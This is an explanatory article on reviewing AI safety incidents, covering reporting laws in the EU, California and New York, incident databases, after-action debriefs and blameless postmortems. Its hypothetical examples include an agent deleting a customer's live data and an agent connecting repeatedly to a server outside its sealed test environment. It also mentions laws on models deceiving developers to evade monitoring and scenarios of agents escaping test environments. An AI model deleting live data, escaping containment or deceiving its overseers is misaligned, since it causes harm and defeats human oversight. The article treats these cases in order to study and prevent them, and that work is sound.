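# Post-incident review of AI safety failures

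## What a formal incident report asks for and what a review adds

A post-incident review is an organised effort to learn how something went wrong and what should change. Airlines, hospitals and computer-security teams have long held such reviews, usually alongside a more bureaucratic practice, the formal incident report. This is a notice with set contents that an organisation sends to an authority or a database, as required by a law, a code or a standing procedure. More companies that build and use artificial intelligence (AI) are now adopting both practices.

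Formal incident reports and post-incident reviews overlap, and some laws require a report to include the results of an investigation. But they serve different readers. A regulator wants to know what happened, how bad it was and whether to step in. The engineers who have to prevent a repeat need to know why it happened, and finding that out usually takes longer and involves more people.

### Terms and an example

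An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's development, testing or use caused harm or broke a safety limit. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) surveys the definitions that regulators and independent groups use and finds no agreement on whether near misses count as incidents. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, counts only events that led to harm, as does the EU's AI Act for the "serious incidents" that companies must report. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, also includes events that nearly caused harm.

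Whether a law covers near misses matters because they may hold most of the evidence. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) cites a hospital study in which fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none. Nobody knows whether AI incidents split in similar proportions, but if they do, a law that covers only serious harm leaves out most of the incidents we could learn from.

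An invented example shows the difference between a report and a review. A firm sells bookkeeping software to small shops and uses an AI agent (an AI model that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks) to tidy its databases. An engineer asks the agent to clear out old test accounts, and it deletes a bakery's live account. The firm restores a backup by that evening, but the bakery loses two days of entries.

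In a formal report, the firm would accurately state when the deletion happened and when somebody noticed it, the model's name and version, the customer affected, the data lost and the steps taken since. Under cause, it might write, also accurately, that the agent mistook a live account for test data.

A review would start from that last line. Why could the agent delete live data at all? Who gave it that permission, and what did that person think it covered? Did the bakery's name, Test Kitchen, lead the agent to mistake the account for a test account? Does the agent's transcript (the record of its inputs, written reasoning, tool calls and outputs) show that it saw last week's sales in the account and went ahead anyway? Had a colleague stopped it from doing the same thing a month earlier and told nobody? Each answer may point to a contributing factor, a condition that made the incident possible,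 more likely or worse. Each may also lead to a corrective action, a change with an owner and a way to check that somebody made it.

Wei and Heim's list of recent harms includes a similar case, in which an AI system accidentally deleted all of a company's code. But the bookkeeping firm might not have to report the bakery's missing entries to any authority, because current laws are meant for much more serious incidents.

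### The legal duties

As of November 2025, Wei and Heim counted four jurisdictions with reporting mandates specific to general-purpose AI: China, the EU, California and South Korea. New York has since finished its own law. The table covers the two European regimes and the Californian one. The European columns are based on the text of the AI Act in the European Commission's *Article 73* and on *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the law firm act legal's summary of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The Californian column is based on Sidhu and colleagues.

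| | EU AI Act, Article 73 | EU Code of Practice, Commitment 9 | California, SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Signatories that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Developers of frontier models |
| To whom | National market surveillance authorities, or in some cases the EU's AI Office | The AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or another appropriate authority if danger is imminent |
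| Trigger | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | The same harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches such as theft of a model's weights | Death or injury from stolen or altered model weights or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer |
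| First deadline | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | 15 days; 10 after a death; 5 for cybersecurity breaches; 2 for critical infrastructure | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury |

It is not entirely clear when Article 73 starts to apply. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave the date as August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation, then appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postpones the core rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses in the Act's Annex III, such as employment and law enforcement, and to 2 August 2028 for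 AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. Its list of postponed provisions does not include Article 73.

*Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, nonetheless treats the reporting duty as postponed to those same two dates. That reading makes practical sense because Article 73 binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are among those postponed. Before December 2027, it is hard to say whom the article would bind. Many older systems may remain exempt even after that. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that Annex III systems already on the market come under the high-risk requirements only if their makers substantially modify them.

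Article 55 of the AI Act obliges providers of the most capable general-purpose models to track and report serious incidents. The Code of Practice is a voluntary way for them to show that they comply. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), the Code's signatories must look for incidents beyond their own logs, in sources including media reports, research papers and incident databases, and must give users and downstream developers a clear way to report incidents.

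California's law goes further than the EU's by requiring developers to report a model that uses deception to get around their controls or monitoring, even if nobody is harmed. The requirement applies only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, known as RAISE, originally set a much higher threshold of death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or a billion dollars in damage. The final version adopts California's term "critical safety incident" and its definition, according to Sidhu and colleagues. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) on the legal news site Mondaq.

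How far do these duties reach into causes? The Code reaches furthest of the two European regimes. act legal lists nine items that a signatory must supply to the best of its knowledge. Seven belong in the first report:

- the start and end dates
- the harm and who suffered it
- the chain of events
- the model involved
- the evidence of its involvement
- the provider's response
- any recommendation to the authorities

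The other two items can come later. One is a root cause analysis, which must cover the model's outputs, the inputs that led to them and any safeguard that failed or was bypassed. The other is any related pattern from monitoring, such as data on near misses. The provider sends updates every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report with all nine items is due within 60 days after that. The Code therefore requires a cause analysis, which in effect obliges the provider to hold some kind of review.

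Article 73 has no such list. It lets a provider send an incomplete first report and then requires an investigation "without delay", with a risk assessment and corrective action. To protect the evidence, the provider must tell the authorities before it investigates in any way that alters the system and could spoil a later evaluation of the causes. The article does not prescribe a method, whom the provider should interview, or whether anyone from outside should take part.

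Few people get to read the formal report. Under Article 73 it goes to the national authority, which must notify the Commission immediately and, where fundamental rights are at stake, also notify the public bodies that protect them. If one company made both the general-purpose model and the system built on it, under the Omnibus the report generally goes to the AI Office, which forwards the relevant information to the authority in the provider's home state. Article 73 does not provide for sharing the report with other developers, who may be running the same kind of agent with the same permissions.

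### Reporting systems as a design choice

A law that forces companies to report deaths within ten days is one way to build a reporting system, and not the only one. Wei and Heim reviewed nine American industries, among them nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, dams and healthcare, and described their reporting systems along seven dimensions:

- the policy goal, either learning about safety or holding someone accountable for harm
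- who submits reports and who receives them
- the type of incident: safety, rights or security
- how far the risk has gone, from a mere hazard through a near miss to actual harm
- whether reporting is voluntary or mandatory
- whether the reporter is named, confidential or anonymous
- what the recipient does next, such as sharing the information, auditing the company or taking regulatory action

The first dimension shapes most of the others. Wei and Heim found that few systems pursue both learning and accountability, because the two goals tend to call for opposite designs. People report their own mistakes more freely to a body that cannot fine them. The standard example is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the American aviation regulator. It is voluntary, removes identities, and has received more than two million reports since 1975. A railway version attracted only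 23 of about 800 companies. Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model would transfer easily to AI, where developers compete hard and have been reluctant to share technical details.

Under this scheme, Article 73 is a mandatory reporting system for actual harms, overseen by a regulator. It is designed mainly for accountability, though the investigation that follows a report also provides some learning.

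### Public databases

The best-known public incident databases are the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository, which accept submissions from the public, and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, which scans reputable news media. The AI Incident Database records alleged events, so an entry is a claim that the editors found worth listing. The database hosts several classification schemes, including one that sorts incidents by the harm done and another that sorts them by technical cause and marks each label as "known" or "potential". According to Sidhu and colleagues, none of the schemes covers the whole collection.

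Researchers have used these collections to find recurring types of harm and to compare what developers worry about with what goes wrong in practice. The collections are much weaker as evidence of causes. A local newspaper could learn from the baker that an AI had wiped her accounts, but had no access to the agent's transcript, the permission settings or the message in which an engineer approved them. Sidhu and colleagues point to a framework for analysing AI-agent incidents (Ezell and colleagues, 2025) that traces failures to the system's training, the context in which it ran and errors such as a misread request. To tell which of these applied, an investigator needs activity logs and system information, and press reports rarely contain either. The researcher Simon Mylius has had language models infer candidate causes from incident reports, but somebody with access to the logs still has to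 check them.

Wei and Heim similarly call the databases a good first step but say the entries often lack the information needed for safety learning, partly because industry participates little. Most of the top contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society.

### What reports do well

None of this makes formal reports a poor substitute for reviews. They do several things that a review cannot.

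Formal incident reports are fast. An authority that hears of a failure within two days can warn others or order a product off the market while the danger lasts. Article 73 gives national authorities seven days to take appropriate measures, and a careful review might still be at the interview stage by then.

A legal duty to report also brings in reports from companies that would prefer to keep quiet. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 90% of the reports in MedWatch, the American drug regulator's database, come from manufacturers that are legally required to submit them. They also cite a 2023 study by Kesari, which found that mandatory reporting of cybersecurity incidents to state attorneys general cut consumers' complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average. Complaints are an indirect measure, and the study was not about AI. Wei and Heim suggest that the duty may have deterred firms from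 unsafe practices. If so, mandatory reporting helped without anyone having to learn the causes of incidents from the reports.

Reports in a common format can also show patterns that no single review would reveal, such as repeated harmful events involving models that lack a certain safeguard. For AI, this mostly hasn't happened yet. Sidhu and colleagues found that the European, OECD and academic templates differ in the technical details they collect and in how they treat causes, which makes their records hard to pool.

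### Where reports fall short

The weaknesses come largely from the same features. A report filed quickly can include only what is known early on. Two days after the deletion, the bookkeeping firm knows what the agent did, but it may not know about the colleague who caught the same mistake a month before, because nobody has asked her. The Commission's template allows for this by requiring only what went wrong and the likely cause at first, and leaving root causes to the final report. Sidhu and colleagues warn that open questions with little guidance may yield uninformative answers unless a formal investigation follows. The quality of a staged report depends on the work done between the stages.

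Fixed fields make records comparable but leave out whatever the form's designer did not foresee. The Commission's template has fields for the product's serial or batch number, its software versions, and harm to users, but not for harm to other people. It also doesn't define "end date", so one company may enter the day it fixed the system and another the day the harm stopped. The OECD's form covers causes better, and so comes closer to a review. It separates direct causes from contributing factors, offers categories such as overreliance and human error, and has space for explanation. But an unusual cause, such as a customer's name triggering the failure, would still have to go in the free-text box, and would be recorded only if someone had noticed it by then.

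A company that knows a regulator may act on its report has reason to word it carefully. The clearest evidence of this comes from other industries. Wei and Heim recount that in American investigations of car defects, manufacturers answered the regulator's requests in misleading and confusing language and denied that the problems were related to safety. One later voluntarily recalled its vehicles over the issues the regulator had identified. These were replies to an investigation, not first reports, so the parallel is loose. Kesari's study offers a closer one. Where state laws exempted breaches of encrypted data, firms did not report thefts in which the thieves had also taken the encryption key. The Commission says that a report on a general-purpose model is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal thinks it remains to be seen whether that principle will hold in practice.

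Finally, one party writes the report. Under Article 73 that is the provider, but a cloud company, a business customer or the person harmed may be the one who saw the signs of an AI incident. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. The bookkeeping firm could honestly report everything it knew and still miss that the baker had called the support line twice that morning.

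Reviews are meant to overcome these limits, but no kind of review overcomes all of them. A debrief held the same afternoon relies on facts as preliminary as any report's. An internal review may be frank but still rest on one company's evidence, and outside investigators depend on the access they are given. A company may also combine these reviews: it may hold a debrief, use its findings in a blameless review and then hire outsiders to check the result.

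| Kind of review | Who takes part | When | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured debrief | The people who took part in the event, with someone to guide the discussion | Soon after the event | A shared account of what each person saw and did |
| Blameless review | The staff involved and their colleagues, with no punishment for honest error | Once the incident is under control | An explanation of why people's actions made sense to them, with corrective actions |
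| Causal analysis | Investigators with access to logs and transcripts, who may rerun the model under changed conditions (model forensics) | Once they have secured the records | Contributing factors, with the evidence for each |
| Independent investigation | People from outside the organisation where the incident arose | Once they have access to evidence | Findings that do not rest on the organisation's word alone |
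| Multi-party review | Several affected or responsible organisations | Once each has evidence to pool | An account that joins their separate views |
| Look-back search | Staff or outsiders who go through old records | Often after a later incident raises the question | Incidents that nobody noticed at the time |

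## Structured debriefs

A structured debrief is often the first review after an incident, because it needs little more than the people who were there and someone to ask them questions. The best-known form is the after-action review, which the U.S. Army developed in the 1970s. According to *Enhancing your practice*, a paper on debriefing in radiology, the Army drew on two earlier practices. During the Second World War, its historians interviewed soldiers right after battle to get an accurate record of the fighting. In training, senior leaders used to lecture units on their performance, usually in a negative tone, and the Army came to think the lectures did more harm than good. In an after-action review, the leader instead asks open questions and the soldiers assess themselves.

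Firefighters, air crews, railway workers and hospital teams now hold similar sessions. "Debrief" can also refer to a separate practice, a session that helps people cope with a traumatic event.

### The four questions

*Learning from safety incidents in high-reliability organizations*, a review of methods that hospitals could borrow from other industries, lists four main questions for an after-action review. In slightly different words, they are:

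1. What was meant to happen?
2. What did happen?
3. Why did the two differ?
4. What should we learn from this and do next time?

The first question may be a formality in the Army, where a written order sets out what the unit was trying to do. AI companies may have nothing so clear. An on-call engineer might think she should keep a test running unless something is plainly broken, while the test's designer expects her to stop it at the first sign of unexpected network traffic. If nobody wrote the rule down, asking the question reveals this problem before anyone discusses the incident itself.

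The third question is about causes, but participants can answer it only for their own actions. The engineer can explain why she let a test continue, but finding out why the AI agent acted as it did requires other methods.

The fourth question should lead to specific changes. In the U.S. Army's *The Leader's Guide to After-Action Reviews* (2013), the unit proposes solutions and identifies who is responsible for carrying them out. Leaders must also revise any standing procedure that turns out to be faulty.

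### How to run a debrief

Everyone in a squad or platoon attends its debrief. For larger units, the U.S. Army may invite only the leaders and other key people. It also brings in the exercise's opposing commander to explain what he planned and why, because his side may know why the unit succeeded or failed. A debrief after an AI incident might include the engineer on call, anyone she consulted, the test's designer and whoever noticed the problem, with the agent's transcript replacing the opposing commander's account.

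The facilitator mostly asks questions and listens. Army facilitators avoid yes-or-no questions, draw in people who seem reluctant to talk and join the discussion only when they need to. They also make sure that the group discusses its mistakes fully. When something went wrong, they refer to people by role, saying "the platoon leader" instead of "Lieutenant Wilson". At the end the facilitator leaves so that the soldiers can talk in private. A platoon's review takes 30 to 45 minutes and a battalion's takes about two hours. A squad leader can also hold one on the spot, using pinecones to represent the soldiers.

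The group then builds a shared timeline. In Army exercises, observers write down the time of everything they see so that they can merge their notes afterwards. The discussion often follows the order of events because that helps people remember them. An unplanned AI incident has no assigned observers, but computer logs can supply many of the times. The facilitator can put these times on a screen and ask the group what is missing.

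Before the debrief, each participant should write a separate account of what they saw, thought and did. People who discuss an event they all witnessed tend to pick up details from one another and may later remember those details as their own. If the most senior person speaks first, the others may adjust their stories without noticing. Ideally, participants also write their accounts before seeing the logs, because reading the logs can change what they remember just as easily.

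The facilitator should also record disagreements. The Army allows soldiers to disagree respectfully but wants them to reach a common understanding, and a group that wants to agree can lose evidence. *Proactive psychological first aid in mass-casualty recovery* describes a team that recovered bodies and held a group review the same evening. One explicit aim was to build a single, coherent memory of the mission. That may have been right for the team's mental health, but an investigator would rather have the separate accounts, including their contradictions.

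### An example: the alert at 01:52

Suppose an AI company tests an agent overnight in a sealed computer environment. The run starts at 22:40 and should finish at 06:00. At 01:52 the monitoring system alerts Dana, the engineer on call, to unexpected network traffic. She investigates and lets the run continue. At 09:20 a colleague discovers that the agent had reached a server outside the environment. Before lunch, Dana writes down what she remembers, and the company holds a debrief at 15:00.

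| Time | What the logs show | What only Dana can supply |
|---|---|---|
| 01:49 | The agent first connects to the outside server | Nothing, as she was asleep |
| 01:52 | The alert goes out, with only the first part of the server's address | That part looked like the company's own update server, which had caused two false alarms the week before |
| 01:58 | Dana opens the alert page for 40 seconds | She was on her phone and couldn't open the agent's transcript |
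| 02:04 | Nothing | She rang Tom, who runs the company's network, and he thought it was the update server again |
| 02:15 | Dana marks the alert "known issue" | The only other button was "stop run". She believed that stopping would waste the night's work and delay the test by a week, because another team had booked the machines |
| 02:15 to 05:40 | The agent makes 41 more connections, and its transcript records each step | Nothing, as she had gone back to bed |

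A report based only on the logs would state that an engineer saw the alert, misclassified it and let the run continue. That is accurate, but it gives the company little to do beyond telling engineers to be more careful. Dana's account adds problems the company can fix, including the shortened address, the false alarms and the lack of a "pause" button.

But Dana has no idea when the traffic started, where it went or what the agent was trying to do. She may also be wrong about her own actions. If she remembers studying the address carefully, the 40 seconds in the log are a reason for the facilitator to ask what she looked at and for how long, though they don't prove her wrong.

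Tom, however, remembers telling her that it was *probably* the update server and that she should check the full address. Nobody recorded the call, so the debrief can't establish who is right, and the notes should include both versions. Then the team that had booked the machines says it would gladly have swapped nights. Dana was wrong about the consequences of stopping the run, but her belief still helps explain her decision. The company could correct that belief for the next engineer by stating in the on-call instructions that nobody needs permission to stop a run.

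### Within hours or after weeks

The U.S. Army holds its reviews during an event or immediately after it. The main reason to do the same after an AI incident is that memory fades, and much of the loss comes early. After two weeks, Dana will probably still remember that she rang Tom. She may not remember his exact words, or that she briefly considered waking her manager and decided against it. The logs record neither, so nobody can recover these details once she forgets them.

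The drawback of an early debrief is that people are under stress. By 15:00 Dana has had a broken night's sleep and may be worried about her job. Stress can make people defensive, and it can make them remember one detail clearly and everything around it poorly. Some of her colleagues may still be busy containing the damage. A night's sleep would help, and by the next day someone may have read enough of the transcript to ask better questions.

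A longer wait gives the accounts more time to contaminate one another. Within two weeks Dana will have read the chat messages about the incident, heard Tom's side and perhaps seen a draft of the formal report. But accounts can merge within an hour even in a debrief held that same afternoon, if everyone talks in one room before anyone has written anything down.

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome as foreseeable once we know it. The alert at 01:52 was the third of its kind in two weeks, and the first two had meant nothing, but in hindsight it looks like an obvious warning. Dana may come to say, sincerely, that she had a bad feeling about it. Everyone in the room at 15:00 knows what happened, so the bias is already present, and it probably gets stronger as people settle on an official account. A facilitator can counter it by showing the alert as it looked on Dana's phone and asking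 what else it could have meant.

A later debrief also gives investigators time to study the logs, lets more people attend, and gives everyone time to think. *Getting the most from after action reviews to improve global health security* concludes that reviews of public-health emergencies are more likely to produce meaningful learning if they include a broad range of perspectives and allow time for reflection.

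Organisations can debrief more than once. The World Health Organization supports three kinds of review, according to *A Knowledge Management System for health emergencies*: one to clear bottlenecks soon after an outbreak starts, others at intervals during a long emergency, and one after it ends. An AI company could similarly collect written accounts within hours, hold a short debrief that day or the next, and meet again once it has analysed the logs.

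Nobody seems to have measured well how much the timing of a debrief matters. *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, 2013) lists the time between event and review among the factors that earlier research had not adequately covered. The case for a quick debrief is therefore based on what psychologists know about memory in general, rather than on trials comparing early debriefs with late ones.

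### Evidence that debriefs work

Tannenbaum and Cerasoli's paper is one of the two main meta-analyses of debriefs (studies that pool the results of many earlier ones). The other is Keiser and Arthur's *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of the After-Action Review (or Debrief)* (2021). Both express the benefit as *d*, the difference between the average scores with and without a debrief, divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores vary). The table also draws on *After-Action Reviews* (2021), in which QIC-WD, an American research centre on the child-welfare workforce, summarises Keiser and Arthur's study.

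| | Tannenbaum and Cerasoli | Keiser and Arthur |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 46 samples from 31 studies, with a total size of 2,136 | 61 studies, with 915 teams and 3,499 individuals |
| Comparison | 17 samples against a group with no debrief; 29 against the same people or teams | A mix of designs, including before-and-after comparisons |
| Outcomes | Performance, from test results, records and ratings | Attitudes, knowledge, processes such as teamwork, and task performance |
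| Average effect | *d* = 0.67 | *d* = 0.79 |
| Facilitator | 0.75 with one, 0.25 without, but only two samples had none | Teams gained most when they led their own debriefs |
| Structure | More seemed better, but the evidence was inconclusive | More was better in the military and made little difference in healthcare |
| Video and other records | Almost no difference | A consistent benefit |

Tannenbaum and Cerasoli describe their average effect as a 25% improvement, a figure that other authors often repeat but that is easy to misread. The percentages in the paper match the usual conversion of *d* into percentiles, so 25% seems to mean that the average team or person with a debrief did better than about 75% of those without one, compared with 50% if debriefs had no benefit. It doesn't mean that they got 25% more done or made 25% fewer mistakes.

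Three samples in the earlier study had extremely large effects, and without them the average effect falls from 0.67 to 0.54. They matter even more for one of the study's main findings, that debriefs work best when the participants, the topic and the measurement all concern the team. The average effect of such debriefs falls from 1.20 to 0.55 without the outliers. Scores based on people's judgement improved more (1.07) than objective ones (0.58).

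The two studies disagree about facilitators. The later one has more weight on this question because the earlier one had only two samples without a facilitator. But the later result is about teams in general, and QIC-WD points out that most of the rigorous studies took place in training. A team that has just finished an exercise can probably run its own discussion, but I would be slower to assume the same of a team whose members may each have contributed to a serious incident.

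Neither body of evidence is especially strong. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli warn that many of the studies they pooled did not assign people to groups at random. An evidence summary from ACU, an Australian university, covers two meta-analyses whose study counts match these. It gives the smaller one a modest rating and the larger one a lower rating, partly because the larger one did not analyse how much results varied between studies. In a separate review of debriefs in critical care, cited by Muñoz (2022), 16 of 22 studies of technical performance favoured debriefs. Still, the findings mostly favour debriefs, and the sessions are short, averaging about 18 minutes in the earlier meta-analysis.

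A bigger problem for incident reviews is that **these studies mainly measure how well people perform afterwards, not whether a debrief uncovers hidden hazards.** Of the 46 samples in the earlier meta-analysis, 40 came from simulations. Trainers can build the difficulties into a simulation, so they may know what went wrong before the debrief starts. By contrast, after the alert at 01:52, only Dana knew about the missing "pause" button, and she didn't know that it mattered.

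A debrief can also bring out new topics without measurably improving later performance. *Effects of using a cognitive aid on content and feasibility of debriefings* compared debriefs after simulated medical emergencies, some of which followed a written guideline. With the guideline, participants repeated themselves less and raised new topics, but the researchers found no effect on teamwork in the final exercise. Measuring only teamwork would have missed the change in what people discussed.

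### Debriefs at AI companies

Little is publicly known about whether AI developers hold debriefs like these or what they learn from them. Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, have proposed a process for developers to respond to incidents with models already in use. *From Crisis to Control* (Neilon, 2024) describes the last stage of this process as "recovery and follow up", where a debrief would naturally fit.

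Exercises would be an easy place to start holding debriefs, because nobody has been harmed and there is less to hide. An OpenAI spokesperson said that its teams work through a range of possible scenarios, according to NDTV's *AI Companies Prepare For Public Backlash After Potential Catastrophic Incident*, which summarises a report by the news site Axios. The article describes some scenarios that AI companies are considering, including a swarm of agents that escapes from a test environment, but doesn't mention whether anyone holds a debrief after the exercises.

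## Blameless reviews

Dana said in the debrief that she had thought the alert was another false alarm, let the run continue and gone back to bed. She might have said much less if she had expected to lose her job over it. A blameless review tries to remove that fear by promising not to punish honest mistakes, so that people can explain why they acted as they did. Software companies usually call it a blameless postmortem, and it normally produces a document that colleagues can read.

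### From hospitals and cockpits to software

Blameless review rests on the psychologist James Reason's distinction between two ways of explaining error. *It is time to talk about people*, a paper on healthcare, explains that his "person approach" blames whoever was closest to the error, while his "system approach" looks at everything that contributed to it. Reason pictured an organisation's defences as slices of Swiss cheese, with an accident happening when the holes in the slices line up. *Creating European guidelines for Chiropractic Incident Reporting and Learning Systems (CIRLS)* summarises his objection to blaming individuals: treating an error as a moral failing separates it from its context. Blaming a nurse who gave the wrong drug may feel satisfying, but it leaves the conditions that led to the error in place for the next nurse.

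Aviation and medicine developed these ideas into "just culture", which tries to learn from errors without excusing everything. It separates honest mistakes from risky behaviour and deliberate rule-breaking, according to *Understanding error culture in veterinary medicine*, a survey of vets in German-speaking countries. Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher and pilot, wrote much of the theory and some of its sharpest criticism. In *Just Culture*, after the accident at Milan's Linate airport, Dekker (2004) attacked the comfortable belief that accidents happen because a few people do stupid things.

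John Allspaw brought the idea to software engineers in 2012 with a post on the engineering blog of Etsy, the online marketplace where he worked. The post also appears on his own site, Kitchen Soap, as *Learning from Failure at Etsy*. Allspaw argued that punishing an engineer starts a cycle. Engineers stop trusting their managers and withhold details, managers lose sight of how people do the work, and faults stay hidden until they cause another failure. He wanted reviews to go beyond the first story, what the engineer should have done, and look for the "second story", why doing something else made sense. The post offered no practical guidance, as Allspaw acknowledged when Etsy (2016) published a guide for people who lead these reviews.

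Google's site reliability engineers, who keep its services running, made blameless reviews routine. *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter in their book, advises teams to decide in advance which events need a postmortem. Common triggers include any loss of data, a long outage, and a monitoring failure that left someone to discover the problem by hand. Senior engineers check each draft, partly to see whether the analysis of causes is deep enough, and the team then shares it widely. Google also rewards candour. One engineer took down a critical service for four minutes with a new release, reversed it at once and later described the episode at a company meeting. He received two bonuses from his peers and applause from thousands of colleagues.

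### What a postmortem contains

*Beyond the ‘Fix-It’ Treadmill*, an article on how software companies use these documents, describes a survey of postmortem templates. The most common parts were a summary, a timeline and a list of actions. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Incident Review and Postmortem Best Practices*, which draws on answers from more than 50 teams, also recommends recording what went well. For the alert at 01:52, the document might look like this:

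| Part | Possible contents |
|---|---|
| Impact | The agent connected at least 42 times to a server outside its sealed environment |
| Timeline | Events from the first connection at 01:49 to the discovery at 09:20, with both versions of the phone call between Dana and Tom |
| Contributing factors | A shortened address in the alert; two recent false alarms; no way to read the transcript on a phone; no "pause" button; no written rule on when to stop a run |
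| What went well | The alert went out within three minutes, and the on-call engineer asked a colleague for a second opinion |
| Corrective actions | Show the full address in every alert (owner: head of monitoring; check: a test alert on Friday). Add a "pause" button (owner: head of testing; check: a drill next month) |

A blameless document still records that the on-call engineer marked the alert "known issue". According to Google's chapter, blameless postmortems are hard to write because the format clearly identifies the actions that led to the incident. Some teams avoid this difficulty by not discussing those actions at all, and so lose the evidence that blamelessness was supposed to bring out. *Is your "blameless" culture really blameless?*, a post on the engineering blog The Friday Deploy, describes meetings in which someone announces that the team can't talk about what a colleague did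 because the culture is blameless.

### The argument for not blaming people

The case for blameless reviews has four premises:

1. The people involved know things that the records don't show.
2. If they fear punishment, they will keep some of those things to themselves.
3. If they believe a promise not to punish honest error, they will talk.
4. The organisation can hold people accountable in other ways.

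People almost certainly know more than the records show. Allspaw lists what an engineer can supply, including her expectations and assumptions. *Beyond the ‘Fix-It’ Treadmill* gives an example from a company where its author watched 12 engineers for three months. A review there revealed that a customer-support team in another state was handling many security problems and had no way to contact the security engineers. Logs rarely show that two teams have never spoken. Even an AI agent's transcript, which is unusually detailed, doesn't include the reasoning of the people who set up the test.

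Most of the evidence that fear stops people from reporting errors comes from medicine. *Assessment of nurse's perceived just culture* cites several studies in which front-line staff were reluctant to report errors because they feared punishment or blame. It also cites evidence that some staff don't report because they doubt that anything will improve, and a promise not to punish them doesn't address that doubt. An employer also can't remove every source of fear, since health workers worry about lawsuits and losing their patients' trust.

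There is less evidence that the promise works. NASA's aviation reporting system, which can't fine anyone, is an encouraging precedent, but nobody knows how many reports it would have received if it could. In *Postmortem Culture*, Google says it is confident that its postmortem culture has led to fewer outages, but gives no figures. A later Google chapter with the same title makes a similar claim based on the company's experience. Even with figures, it would be hard to isolate the effect of blamelessness, because a company that invests in postmortems probably also invests in testing and monitoring.

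Turner, Dekker and colleagues reported in 2022 that a "restorative" form of just culture improved both the quality of recommendations and the experience of "second victims", practitioners who suffer psychologically or professionally after an error. Better recommendations are close to the purpose of a review. However, Dekker is a leading advocate of the approach, and recommendations can prevent failures only if people act on them.

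Staff also have to believe the promise that they won't be blamed. *Beyond the ‘Fix-It’ Treadmill* describes a typical meeting in which someone is assigned to remind everyone that they are blameless. Whether they believe it may depend on who is in the room. An employee has reason to be careful if the manager attending the review also decides on her promotion. Managers can't remove all of the risk, since a company's promise doesn't bind a prosecutor.

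### Recklessness and accountability

Just culture still allows for blame when someone deserves it. It wouldn't protect Dana, for example, if she had switched off the alerts so that she could sleep. *Just Culture for Medical Students*, a teaching session, distinguishes human error from at-risk and reckless behaviour, and teaches that each calls for a different response.

Someone still has to decide which category an action belongs in, and the same action can look different depending on its context. The Friday Deploy describes an engineer who bypasses three warnings before a destructive command. She looks reckless, but if every example in the official documentation included the setting that skips the warnings, she did what the company had taught her to do.

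Dekker (2008), in *Just culture*, argues that this problem is general. Proposals for just culture all call for a clear line between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. He thinks guilt depends on the language people use to describe the incident and is not a fixed property of the act, so the important question is who gets to draw the line. A prosecutor may say that honest staff have nothing to fear because he knows negligence when he sees it. *Retributive and Restorative Just Cultures*, a chapter by Dekker, asks whether he or anyone else can recognise it.

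Dekker's point is a good reason to find out what happened before classifying anyone's behaviour, but a weaker reason never to classify it. Some cases are clear even though others are hard to classify, and a company that discovers that an engineer deliberately disabled a safeguard and hid it has to respond. The company can reduce the risk of unfairness by ensuring that the people who run the review don't also decide on discipline. Allspaw adds that the staff who do the work should help to define appropriate behaviour, because managers can't work it out alone.

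Dekker takes seriously a milder version of the objection, that everyone will blame the system and nobody will take responsibility. *Building a Just Culture* quotes his reply that improving systems is not enough, because the people closest to the risk almost always have some discretion. He wants to change what accountability means. According to the publisher's summary of a later edition of his *Just Culture*, retributive accountability means establishing who broke which rule and what the consequences should be, so an "account" is something people have to settle. Restorative accountability starts from the harm and means working out who has to repair it. Allspaw's engineers are accountable in roughly this restorative sense. They explain their mistake in detail, help design the fix and teach colleagues how to avoid the same error.

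Blameless review works best when a conscientious engineer has made a single mistake. The Friday Deploy suggests that if the same person causes repeated incidents, the problem probably lies with that person, whereas the same mistake by many people indicates a fault in the system. One review can't tell these cases apart, so managers still have to look for patterns and deal with them outside the review.

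### Managers and paperwork

Blameless reviews may also protect managers whose decisions contributed to an incident. An engineer's mistake leaves a log entry, but the incident's records may not show that a manager decided six months earlier to leave the monitoring team short of staff. Reason's approach should lead investigators to such decisions, because managers are responsible for many of the weaknesses in a system's defences. In practice, reviews may not get that far, as broad findings about the organisation were among the least common elements in the surveyed templates.

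Defenders can reply that this fault comes from how people run reviews, and that blamelessness doesn't require it. The Pragmatic Engineer recommends asking whether a team has enough people, whether it has neglected old systems and whether it is clear who owns each service. These are good questions, but the managers who would have to answer them often commission the review as well, and a rule against blaming anyone gives them a polite way to avoid answering. A blameless review can find a manager's mistake only if someone with enough standing asks about it.

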